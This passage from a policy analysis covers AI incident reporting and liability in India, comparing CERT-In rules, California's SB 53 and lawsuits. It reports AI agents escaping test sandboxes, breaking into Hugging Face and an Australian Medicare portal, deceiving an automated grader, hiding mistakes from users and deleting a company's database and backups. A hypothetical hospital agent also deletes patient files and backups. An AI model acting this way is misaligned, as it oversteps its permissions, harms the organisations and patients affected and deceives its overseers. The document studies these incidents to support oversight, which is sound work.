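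The agent should go back to needing approval whenever the developer updates the model, or when the agent tries something outside its limits. A blocked attempt does the company no harm and gives it an early warning. The payment system should restore the approval requirement automatically, because people can talk themselves out of acting on a warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

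## Mandatory reporting of AI incidents

Ravindran and Joshi want mandatory incident reporting because the facts about the summer's escapes came out slowly. By their account, OpenAI took about two months to fully understand what its agents had done, and needed Hugging Face's disclosure to do so.

A reporting duty can't make a company notice an attack it has missed, but OpenAI's staff had noticed a good deal. If the law had required a report after the 27 June alert, an outside authority would have heard about the problem about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone at the authority would still have had to recognise the problem's importance, which OpenAI's own on-call staff had not done.

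### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule must specify which events trigger it, who must report, to whom and how fast, what the report contains, and what becomes public. The trigger matters most, because even a six-hour deadline has no effect on events the rule doesn't cover.

Several parties may each know different things about the same incident. In July, Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but only OpenAI could find out why its agents had done it. Requiring both the victim and the developer to report makes it more likely that their accounts will be connected, especially if all reports go to one place. Otherwise, CERT-In might hear from a hospital and the RBI from a bank, with neither aware that the same model was involved.

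The right deadline for reporting an AI incident depends on what the recipient can do with the information. Stolen passwords should be reported within hours, because their owners can still change them. Working out how training produced the AI's behaviour can take weeks, so it makes sense to ask for a short first notice and a fuller report later. For an agent, the first notice should probably include the model and version, the tools and passwords it had, what it accessed, and whether any copies are still running.

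A reporting trigger for "unexpected behaviour" is much harder to write than one for a data breach. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) describes a data breach as the taking of information from a system without the owner's knowledge or authorisation. The owner knows what it authorised and can usually see from the logs what information left the system.

Whether an agent's behaviour counts as unexpected depends on who is judging it. A developer that has seen its agents cheat many times could argue that the next case is no surprise, while a small company might be surprised by something routine. Agents also do useful things nobody told them to do, such as trying another file format when the first one fails. A drafter would do better to list acts that investigators can check, such as using a password nobody had given the agent, entering a system outside its task, or switching off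 monitoring. Concealment belongs on the list too, though telling a hidden mistake from an incomplete summary takes more judgement.

### India's existing reporting duties

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) already require companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The directions list 20 types of incident, including unauthorised access, data breaches and attacks on e-governance applications. Organisations must also keep system logs for 180 days. The maximum penalty in 2022 was a year in prison, a fine of ₹1 lakh, or both, and Parliament raised the maximum fine to ₹1 crore in 2023.

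CERT-In's FAQs are not legally binding, but they make the duty more manageable. An organisation can report what it knows within six hours and send the rest later. The six-hour limit applies to listed incidents that also meet one of these tests:

- a severe attack on public information infrastructure
- a data breach or leak
- a large-scale or frequent incident, such as intrusion into computers or websites
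- an effect on human safety

Whoever notices an incident has to report it, and a contract can't transfer that duty or keep the incident secret. A bank and its AI supplier therefore can't agree to leave all the reporting to one of them.

The last entry on CERT-In's list covers attacks on AI systems. CERT-In gives the example of someone feeding a model deceptive data to make it malfunction. When an AI agent is the attacker, the ordinary entry for unauthorised access applies instead.

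The Digital Personal Data Protection Act will add a duty to report breaches of personal data from 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 7* and Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. Under the official text reproduced in *Rule 7*, an organisation that becomes aware of a breach will have to inform each affected person. It will also have to report the breach within 72 hours, according to the Hogan Lovells article.

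The Data Protection Board, which is to oversee this, may not be ready either. The provisions that set it up took effect in November 2025, but Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, called it "absent in fact" in August 2026. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, was still asking in late November whether it was prepared.

The national AI incident database proposed in the 2025 guidelines is the only one of these measures designed for AI. It could record many events that are neither cyberattacks nor data breaches, but reporting would be voluntary and penalty-free.

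### Agent incidents that no Indian rule covers

Many of the incidents that worried writers in September fall outside both mandatory schemes.

- **Harm within an agent's permissions.** The invoice agent in Pune could overpay suppliers all weekend, or the Mumbai bank's agent could start rejecting Marathi speakers, without anyone breaking into anything.
- **Concealment.** An agent might hide a mistake from its user, as some of OpenAI's models did, or cheat in a test. An Indian company with such a case would have no clear duty to report it.
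- **Flaws that an agent finds but doesn't use.** CERT-In treats the reporting of a vulnerability as voluntary when there is no incident connected to it.
- **Trouble inside a developer's own systems.** CERT-In's general definition of an incident includes unauthorised use of a computer to store information, which describes the notes on OpenAI's server rather well. But its list of reportable types has no obvious entry for them, and the severity tests would probably exclude them anyway.

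The last gap is the most serious, because problems inside the developer's systems can appear weeks before an attack on anyone else. It is also the hardest for India to close, since most of those systems are abroad.

### California's rule for frontier developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models, defined as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

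A company can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face that penalty.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
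- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

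These thresholds are so high that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident didn't meet them (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt, and the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated grader.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

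This is a better trigger for agents because it describes an act and doesn't require a death first. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the message board in May or the July break-in at OpenAI's own research computers, since neither involved another organisation's security. The company has an obvious interest in keeping its internal problems outside the definition, but those problems could give the earliest warning.

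California's approach is spreading to other states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes laws in New York and Illinois that also include incident reporting. Singer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament in November show in unusual detail how slowly news of an agent incident can travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in chronological order.

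In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the main national cyber officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

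OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still thought the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. At least 29 of those days passed after the company had recorded what happened, and a reporting deadline for OpenAI could have eliminated nearly all of that delay. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, which was up to 54 days, or the day and a half that the warning then sat in an inbox in Canberra.

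### If the agent had breached an Indian portal

Suppose an American developer's agent had broken into an Indian government health-statistics portal, with the same dates and times as in Australia.

| Rule | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadline | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions | Developer | 12 August, or earlier if it noticed sooner | Six hours later | Yes, as CERT-In reads them |
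| CERT-In directions | Portal's operator | When the email arrives or someone reads it | 8.42 am on 10 September, or 8.12 pm on 11 September | Yes |
| Data protection rules | Portal's operator | When it becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours later | Not until May 2027, and only for personal data |
| SB 53 | Developer | 12 August, or earlier if it discovered the breach sooner | 27 August | No, because the harm is too small |

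The directions don't settle whether an unread email counts as bringing an incident to someone's notice. If it does, the operator would miss the deadline before anyone opened the message. Waiting for staff to confirm the flaw would also be risky, because CERT-In counts suspected incidents as well as real ones.

OpenAI's email to Australia was about a "security vulnerability". A developer might use the same label to argue that it had no duty to report, but the argument would be weak because the agent had already used the flaw to read internal files.

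It is less certain that CERT-In could enforce the duty abroad. Its FAQs apply the directions to "any entity whatsoever" and cite a section of the Information Technology Act that extends the law to offences abroad involving computers in India. Foreign companies that serve Indian users must also name a contact person. OpenAI has many users in India, so CERT-In would have a contact there and some commercial leverage. But even a fine of ₹1 crore, a little over $100,000, would matter little to a large developer, and a laboratory with no Indian business could probably ignore the duty.

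California has much more power than India over developers based in the state, but a report filed there might never reach India. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. Even if California lowered its reporting threshold, India would need a separate arrangement to receive the reports.

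### Objections to mandatory reporting

A broad reporting rule could overwhelm the authorities. A bank whose agent misbehaved 80 times a day would have to report about 29,000 incidents a year. If one in a million of a developer's runs went wrong, a review of a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

Few of those would need urgent attention. An Indian rule could require immediate reports when an agent enters another organisation's system or seriously harms someone, and regular totals for lesser problems. A sudden rise in those totals after a model update could alert the RBI to a fault that no single bank had recognised.

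Reports can also expose security weaknesses. If the government had published OpenAI's email before Services Australia fixed the portal, other attackers could have tried the same route. Even a confidential collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target. It would be safer to send the technical details only to the organisation that has to fix the flaw and give the central authority a shorter account.

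Confidentiality shouldn't last indefinitely, since companies and ministries may both want to hide an embarrassing incident. California plans to publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents every year from 2027. That protects the companies, but an Indian bank won't learn from it which model was involved. A short public account that names the model, released after the problem is fixed, would be more useful to buyers.

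The hardest objection to answer is that firms will look less hard for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. If it had never searched, it would have had nothing to report under CERT-In's directions or SB 53, because both reporting deadlines start running only when someone knows about the incident. Heavier penalties for late reporting could make companies even less willing to look. CERT-In has said it will use its penalties when non-compliance is deliberate, which would be hard to prove against a company that never checked.

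A duty to monitor agents and keep records would reduce this advantage, and inspectors could check compliance even when a company had reported nothing. Employees can also help, and SB 53 protects those whose work covers critical safety incidents when they disclose serious dangers. It also lets members of the public report such incidents. The guidelines' promise of no penalties has some merit too. India could require companies to report serious incidents, impose no reporting fine on those that do so promptly, and reserve fines for those that conceal an incident or fail to keep the required logs.

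## Accountability when an AI agent causes harm

Chatterjee's article calls for accountability frameworks as well as stronger safeguards and testing. When prevention fails and somebody loses money, data or their health, a court or regulator has to decide who must explain what happened, who pays, and who has to fix the system.

Harm caused by an AI agent is harder to trace to a person than harm caused by ordinary software, where investigators can usually find the instruction responsible and who wrote it, because an agent chooses many of its own steps. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds, according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026). Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the Claude model it ran on, and PocketOS gave it access, so each company could plausibly blame the other two.

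Negligence usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A developer can't predict which mistake its model will make, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take, as *Acting with AI* (2026) points out. But both can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones. That is enough to give each some duty of care, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the damages between them.

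An AI agent can't be the defendant. India's Contract Act of 1872 defines an agent as a person who acts for another, and software isn't a person and has no assets to pay with.

### What Indian law provides now

India has no separate law on AI liability, and ThePrint reported in September that no AI-related consumer case had reached the Indian courts. Existing laws offer several routes to compensation, but all of them have gaps.

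Section 43 of the Information Technology Act entitles people to compensation if someone accesses, damages or deletes their data without permission. It suits a break-in better than an accident caused by an agent that already had access. If a company lets an agent clean up its database and the agent deletes records, a court would have to decide whether the company's permission covered the deletion. Prison terms under the act require dishonesty or fraud, which would be hard to show if nobody intended the harm.

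Section 43A is more useful to individuals. A company that handles sensitive data negligently must compensate the people affected, as Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Regime* notes, and medical records count as sensitive. But the data protection act will abolish this remedy in May 2027. From then on, an organisation will be responsible for personal data even when a supplier processes it, whatever their contract says. Accidentally destroying data will count as a breach. Poor security could bring a penalty of up to ₹250 crore, but the money will go to the government rather than to victims.

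The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 looks more promising. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) say they think model developers could count as manufacturers under the act. Companies that adapt models could count as sellers or service providers, and companies that only use models could count as service providers. Everyone in the chain therefore fits one of the act's categories, but the act assumes that their roles are easy to separate, which is often untrue of AI.

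Product liability under the act covers injury, damage to other property, and distress that follows from either, but not purely economic loss. A customer who loses money can instead complain of deficient service, which includes negligent service. The act doesn't cover free services, so users of a free chatbot may have no claim.

Businesses mostly have to rely on contracts, because consumer law generally excludes commercial buyers. Under the Contract Act, they can recover losses that follow naturally from a breach, but not remote ones, and suppliers can limit the amount. According to Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*, contracts mostly determine who bears the loss while the law remains unclear. A patient or borrower who never signed the contract had no chance to negotiate it.

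### Graded liability in the 2025 guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for graded liability based on function, risk and care, the factors in their accountability principle. This is fairer than a fixed rule, because a supplier that warned its customer to protect the backups should pay less than one that hid a known fault.

The committee didn't say how to weigh the three factors or what happens when one party can't or won't pay. Suppose a court awards a patient ₹10 lakh and assigns 40% of the blame to a developer abroad. If each party owes only its own share and the developer ignores the judgment, the patient gets ₹6 lakh. If the patient can collect the whole sum from any one party, a hospital or supplier may have to cover the missing ₹4 lakh. Kumar and colleagues suggest learning from an American doctrine that makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable to the consumer.

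ThePrint reports that a Los Angeles jury in March divided blame for harm to a young woman who had used Meta's and Google's platforms compulsively as a child, holding Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%. But both companies were in court to defend themselves, and the jury didn't have to reconstruct an AI agent's decisions.

The guidelines also note an RBI committee's recommendation that regulators be "tolerant" of first-time or one-off errors by AI in finance. That makes some sense for penalties, since a bank that took reasonable care may still have an accident. It makes less sense for compensation, because a borrower's loss is no smaller when the error is the bank's first. One-off errors are also hard to identify when a thousand companies use the same model, because the same fault could occur once at each company and look like an isolated accident every time.

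The committee recognised that the Information Technology Act needs updating. The act protects online intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but only if they don't start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the content. An agent that writes and sends its own emails does at least two of these things, so the company running it would struggle to claim the protection. The committee wanted clear liability rules in the short term, but India still didn't have them a year later.

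### What sector regulators expect

In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This claim is too strong because the guidelines are voluntary. Binding limits have to come from existing laws and sector regulators.

Financial regulators have gone furthest in holding firms responsible for the AI they use. The RBI already expects lenders to answer for models they buy. The securities regulator, SEBI, amended its rules in February 2025 to make the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of their AI tools, whether they built the tools or bought them. An investor can therefore complain to a broker without finding out whose model it used. The firm alone answers to SEBI, but it can still try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

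The telecom regulator has so far only given advice, which creates no right to compensation for customers harmed by AI. Business Standard's *AI offers opportunity but needs safeguards, right governance* (2026) reports a speech that the regulator's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, gave at an industry event on 14 September. He asked companies to test models before use, keep logs of decisions and retain human oversight of high-impact systems. He also asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong decision, and whether services would continue if an AI function failed. One of his examples was a fraud filter that wrongly flags a customer as a scammer and cuts off their service.

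Hospitals have no close equivalent of the RBI or SEBI to supervise their administrative software, so people harmed by an AI agent there depend much more on general laws.

### The Data Security Council's guide

The main idea in the Data Security Council of India's October guide is that liability should follow control. Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) lists the groups among which the guide divides responsibility:

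- organisations that use AI
- service providers and integrators
- product companies and start-ups
- providers of tools and frameworks
- cloud and infrastructure providers
- model providers

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers and controls the agent's decisions bears most of the liability. If it buys the agent as a service, more of the liability may rest with its suppliers. The guide calls this a paradox, because the control that makes a system safer also leaves its owner with fewer others to hold liable. A hospital that keeps its agent in-house to protect patients' privacy could face more legal risk than one that sends the same records to a cloud service. Lawmakers should avoid penalising that choice.

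An industry body's guide calls it "legally flawed" to treat liability as an either/or choice between the user organisation and its suppliers. It also warns that AI can enter a company through browsers, office assistants and software updates, so a company might be liable for an agent it didn't know it had. The guide is useful for anyone drafting a contract or making an inventory of AI tools, but it isn't law, and a judge may apply the same legal doctrines differently.

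### A hospital loses its records

Suppose a private hospital in Nagpur buys a records agent from a supplier in Bengaluru, which built it on an American developer's model. A clerk tells the agent to remove duplicate patient files. The agent mistakes patients with similar names for duplicates and deletes 4,000 files. When a backup restores some of them, the agent deletes the backup too. A week later, a doctor who can't see a patient's allergy record prescribes penicillin, and the patient becomes seriously ill.

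| Claim | Main legal basis | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient against hospital | Deficient service, or negligent handling of sensitive data until May 2027 | Contents of her file, time of deletion, treatment notes | The agent deleted the proof of her allergy |
| Hospital against supplier | Contract | The clerk's instruction, the agent's permissions, every command it ran | A limit on damages |
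| Supplier against developer | Contract | Model version, the exact input and output, the developer's test results | The developer and most of its records are abroad |

The patient has the simplest claim. She paid for treatment, and the hospital has to provide it safely whether a clerk or a machine lost the file. She must still show that the missing record caused the injury. An old prescription or a copy of her file could prove that she had told the hospital about the allergy. If the doctor should have asked her about it anyway, the hospital may be more liable, but the supplier can argue that the deletion wasn't the main cause.

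Another patient might suffer no injury but have to repeat ₹12,000 worth of scans. Because her loss is economic, she would do better to complain of deficient service than to bring a product liability claim. A patient at a hospital that treats everybody free would have no claim under consumer law, but the Supreme Court held in 1995 that the law does cover free patients at a hospital that charges others.

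The hospital then seeks compensation from the supplier. If restoring the records costs ₹1.5 crore and the contract limits damages to one year's fee of ₹20 lakh, the hospital bears the other ₹1.3 crore, as well as whatever it owes the patients. The supplier may reply that it had instructed the hospital, in its manual, to keep the backups where the agent could not access them. The supplier could also bring a claim against the hospital if the hospital had changed the agreed settings or refused to pay the supplier's fees.

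The result may depend on who can prove what the agent did. *Acting with AI* proposes using the log of the user's interaction with the agent as the main evidence. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a fuller record that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, including each handoff between agents. For the hospital, such a record should show whether the clerk's instruction was ambiguous, the supplier's software mislabelled the files, or the model ignored a clear limit.

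The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. The PocketOS agent's statement that it had "violated every principle" it had been given made a memorable headline, but a language model can produce a convincing confession without an accurate record of why it acted.

CERT-In's 180-day minimum for keeping system logs is too short, because a consumer has two years to bring a complaint. A patient who discovers the harm after eight months could have a valid claim and no logs to support it. A hospital should keep records of an agent's actions for at least two years, somewhere the agent can't delete them.

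### When the developer is abroad

The supplier may be unable to pass its losses on to the developer. The developer's terms probably limit its liability and may require disputes to go to an American court. The supplier could show what the model received and returned, but only the developer knows whether it had found the same fault in its tests. Even if an Indian court ordered the developer to disclose those tests and pay damages, the supplier might need American courts to enforce the order. Mohanty also lists cross-border disputes among the problems agents create, and recommends technical standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions.

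Under section 86 of the Consumer Protection Act, a seller can be liable for a product's harm if the manufacturer is unknown, isn't subject to Indian law or can't be made to obey an Indian order. The Bengaluru supplier might therefore be liable in place of the American developer. This might not help the patient, because the supplier sold the agent to the hospital rather than to her, and a court would first have to treat the software as a product. If the rule did apply, a start-up with a dozen staff could have to pay for harm caused by the software of one of the world's richest companies.

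### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California can act against a developer much more directly. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident and others. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, removed safeguards, missed or ignored signs of escape, and misled the public about its precautions.

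Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues in effect that OpenAI knew its agents might misbehave and that their sandbox was weak, so it didn't have to predict that they would choose Hugging Face. This answers the foreseeability problem well, at least for testing. OpenAI's and METR's reports support much of the claim about warning signs. Bonta still has to prove that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety.

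The case rests on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants an end to the unfair practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and $2,500 per violation from each liable defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices.

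The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000. If it instead counted each Californian who had received misleading assurances, a million people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty, and it would also protect computers in India.

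OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting records from a company based there, a hospital in Nagpur can expect to have even more difficulty.

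### The case for deployer liability

The deployer decides to use the agent, sets its task and gives it access. The hospital in the example could have protected its backups at little cost, and having to pay for lost records would give it a reason to do so. Courts already tend to think this way about simpler tools. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) predicts that courts would hold a user responsible for errors in a contract drafted with ChatGPT, much as if the user had written it in a word processor.

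Deployer liability is also practical for victims. The patient knows which hospital treated her and can bring a case in India without learning who trained the model.

The argument weakens as agents become more autonomous. A clerk whose single instruction leads to 50 unseen steps has far less control than someone correcting a draft. A small hospital might have to pay for a fault it couldn't have detected, or give up a tool that helps its patients. It might also be unable to pay a large award, leaving victims with little compensation.

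### The case for developer liability

Only the developer can correct faults that arise in training, such as the rewards for cheating that OpenAI found. If a faulty update affects a thousand hospitals, a single repair by the developer is much cheaper than separate precautions at each one. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an agent's harmful act doesn't break the chain of liability when the developer created the risk and failed to reduce it. A user's malicious instruction might break the chain, though the developer could still share the blame if the tool was too easy to exploit.

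Large developers can usually afford to compensate victims, and the threat of many claims would give them a reason to look for faults before release.

The argument for making the developer pay weakens when the harm depends on local choices. A developer can't know that a hospital has given an agent access to both its records and its backups. If the developer had to pay anyway, it might forbid medical uses or leave India, and hospitals might become less careful. An Indian victim would also find a claim against the developer the hardest to enforce.

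### Paying the victim first

It would probably be better to let the patient collect the full amount from the hospital, and then let the hospital and supplier recover what they can from whoever was at fault. This would spare patients a technical dispute between companies, and graded liability would still decide who ultimately pays. Small hospitals would need insurance to cover these claims.

The hospital and supplier would also need a way to get evidence from the developer. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), a law firm's report, recommends tying liability to control. It also describes European rules that give claimants rights to evidence and let courts presume causation unless the defendant disproves it. An Indian court with similar powers could presume that the model was at fault if the developer refused to hand over its test results. The developer might still refuse to pay,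 but it could no longer win the case just by withholding records kept in California.

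## How the proposals could become law in India

India could adopt parts of the September proposals without waiting for Parliament. Agencies can publish guidance, regulators can give orders to the firms they supervise, and the government can make rules under the Information Technology Act. A new Act could do much more, but would probably take years. The times in the table are rough estimates based on recent cases.

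| Route | Who issues it | Time needed | Whom it binds | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | CERT-In, MeitY and other agencies | Days or weeks | Nobody, formally | Advice on all the proposals |
| CERT-In directions | CERT-In | About two months | Companies, data centres and government bodies | Reporting of cyber incidents, log-keeping |
| Sector directions | RBI, SEBI and other regulators | Several months | Firms in one sector | Testing, limits on agents, reporting and accountability in that sector |
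| Rules under the Information Technology Act | Central government | About four months | Mainly online platforms and critical computer systems | Some access limits and security duties |
| New Act | Parliament | Years | Anyone Parliament names, including the state | All the proposals |

### Guidance and CERT-In's October alert

According to the law firm JSA (2026), CERT-In can issue guidelines, advisories and white papers on preventing and reporting cyber incidents. On 15 October, CERT-In published an alert about AI agents in its *Advisories*, rated critical, which covers two kinds of attack.

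The first kind came from AI developers' own tests. Several developers told CERT-In that models under research and evaluation had entered the live systems of Indian organisations, none of which noticed. The agents got in with login details left in application settings and public code, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. They read business records, including personal data and confidential material. In separate operations, agents found and reused the same exposed login.

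Criminals carried out the second kind, using publicly available AI hacking tools to attack Indian organisations for money. The tools cut the time between entry and damage from days to a few hours. When victims fixed only some of their weaknesses, the attackers returned within days and attacked on a larger scale.

Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) carry the same Press Trust of India (PTI) report. According to its summary line, every incident came to light only through the AI provider. That is true of the stray test agents, but CERT-In found the criminal campaign through its own forensic work and searches. India can therefore detect some agent attacks itself, but it depended on developers to learn about the others.

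CERT-In called the developers' disclosures "voluntary", which is odd because it interprets its reporting directions broadly. If those directions bind any entity anywhere, a developer whose agent had taken an Indian company's personal data should have had to report it within six hours. CERT-In may have used the word loosely, or it may not have tried to apply the duty to companies abroad. In the second case, the directions would be a less reliable source of early warnings from American laboratories.

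Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) describes the weaknesses the agents used as old and well known. Experts in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) took the alert as a reason to tighten security. An organisation that removed passwords from its public code would have closed one of the routes the agents used, whatever model they ran on.

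CERT-In had already published broader advice in May. The blueprint from CERT-In (2026) covers AI-assisted attacks and recommends, among other things:

- assigning responsibility for security within the organisation
- reducing the number of systems exposed to attack
- checking suppliers
- testing defences continuously
- preparing staff and plans for an incident

Organisations are "encouraged" to follow the blueprint according to how critical their operations are. Neither the blueprint nor the October alert creates a legal duty, but an organisation that finds a stray agent in its systems may have to report it under the 2022 directions.

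Ignoring CERT-In's advice can still be risky. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) writes that CERT-In's advisories serve as de facto benchmarks, and that the agency has sometimes required organisations to show that they followed them. Under draft changes to the rules for online intermediaries, companies would also be expected to comply with official advisories and clarifications.

This would make guidance more effective, but an agency can write an advisory in a few days without consulting anyone. MeitY ran into this problem in March 2024, when it advised platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models in India. Start-ups protested, lawyers questioned whether the advisory had any legal basis, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. The power to delay releases that Padmanabhuni proposes would need a much firmer legal basis.

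CERT-In's binding directions are a better way to start mandatory reporting. The agency issued directions in April 2022 and gave most organisations 60 days to comply. It could use the same power to add specific acts by AI agents, such as using a password nobody gave them, to its list of reportable incidents. But that power covers only cybersecurity, so CERT-In couldn't make a bank report that its AI loan agent had started rejecting Marathi speakers.

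### Directions from sector regulators

The RBI could require that report, because it can give banks binding directions under banking law. It could also make banks test agents before use, limit what agents may do without approval, and compensate customers for errors. SEBI has already done part of this by making the firms it regulates responsible for their AI tools' output.

Regulators can move fairly quickly. The RBI took less than six months to turn its June draft on model risk into final guidance, although banks would have needed more time to prepare for binding rules. It can issue warnings even faster. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026) describes one that the RBI sent to all commercial banks on 27 April, and another for non-bank payment companies. Both are about attackers who use AI, so they do little for a customer whose bank's agent treats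 them unfairly.

A supplier that sells the same agent to a bank, a stockbroker and an insurer may have to satisfy three regulators. The AI Governance Group proposed in the 2025 guidelines could reduce the duplication by getting regulators to accept a common set of test results. But neither the group nor the RBI can do much to help people whose employer or hospital uses a faulty agent, because no regulator in employment or healthcare has comparable powers.

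### Rules under the Information Technology Act

The central government can make rules under the Information Technology Act without a new law. It must lay them before Parliament, which can change or cancel them, but they can take effect before Parliament debates them. MeitY published draft rules on labelling deepfakes and other AI-generated content in October 2025 and issued the final version in February 2026. Platforms such as X and Instagram now have three hours to remove such content after a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

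These rules can't go beyond the Act. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have let a government unit label online claims about the government as false, partly because it went beyond the Act. A rule that created a powerful AI regulator would be open to the same challenge.

The rules may also be hard to enforce against companies that run agents. The main penalty for platforms that break the rules is losing their protection from liability for users' content, which those companies may not have.

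The Act is more useful for critical infrastructure. It lets the government designate important computer systems as protected, decide who may access them and set their security practices. The government could then bar agents from a power grid's control systems, or let them read data but not change settings. These powers wouldn't cover an ordinary car-parts maker's payment system.

Rules under the data protection act could help with testing. When an MP asked whether India had independent bodies to audit AI-based data processing, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology pointed to that act and its 2025 rules. From May 2027, organisations that the government designates as significant handlers of personal data will have to appoint an independent data auditor and check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights. These requirements could cover biased lending, but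 an agent that broke into a supplier's systems without touching personal data would fall outside the audit.

The government can also set conditions as a customer. It plans to approve a panel of companies that can bid when departments want AI systems, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Without a new law, it could require companies to agree to independent tests and prompt incident reports before joining the panel, and those with the most to gain from government contracts would have a strong reason to comply.

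In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. This would be a form of tiered access based on a model's origin instead of its risk. It would protect those sectors from another shutdown like June's, but it wouldn't make an untested Indian model any safer. If Indian models were worse at finding security flaws, the policy could leave the sectors easier to attack.

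### A new Act of Parliament

Parliament could enact every proposal from September in a single Act. The Act could create Padmanabhuni's proposed regulator, require reports of incidents that aren't cyberattacks, and give victims a right to developers' records. It could also bind employers, hospitals and government departments, which the faster routes mostly don't cover.

An AI Act's main duties could start years after Parliament passes it. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023. The government took until November 2025 to issue the rules that put it into operation, and the main duties start in May 2027, 45 months after the act passed. If Parliament passed an AI Act in December 2027 and the government moved at the same speed, the main duties would start in September 2031. Parliament could avoid much of this delay by writing the urgent duties into the Act, with a fixed start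 date, and leaving only technical details to later rules.

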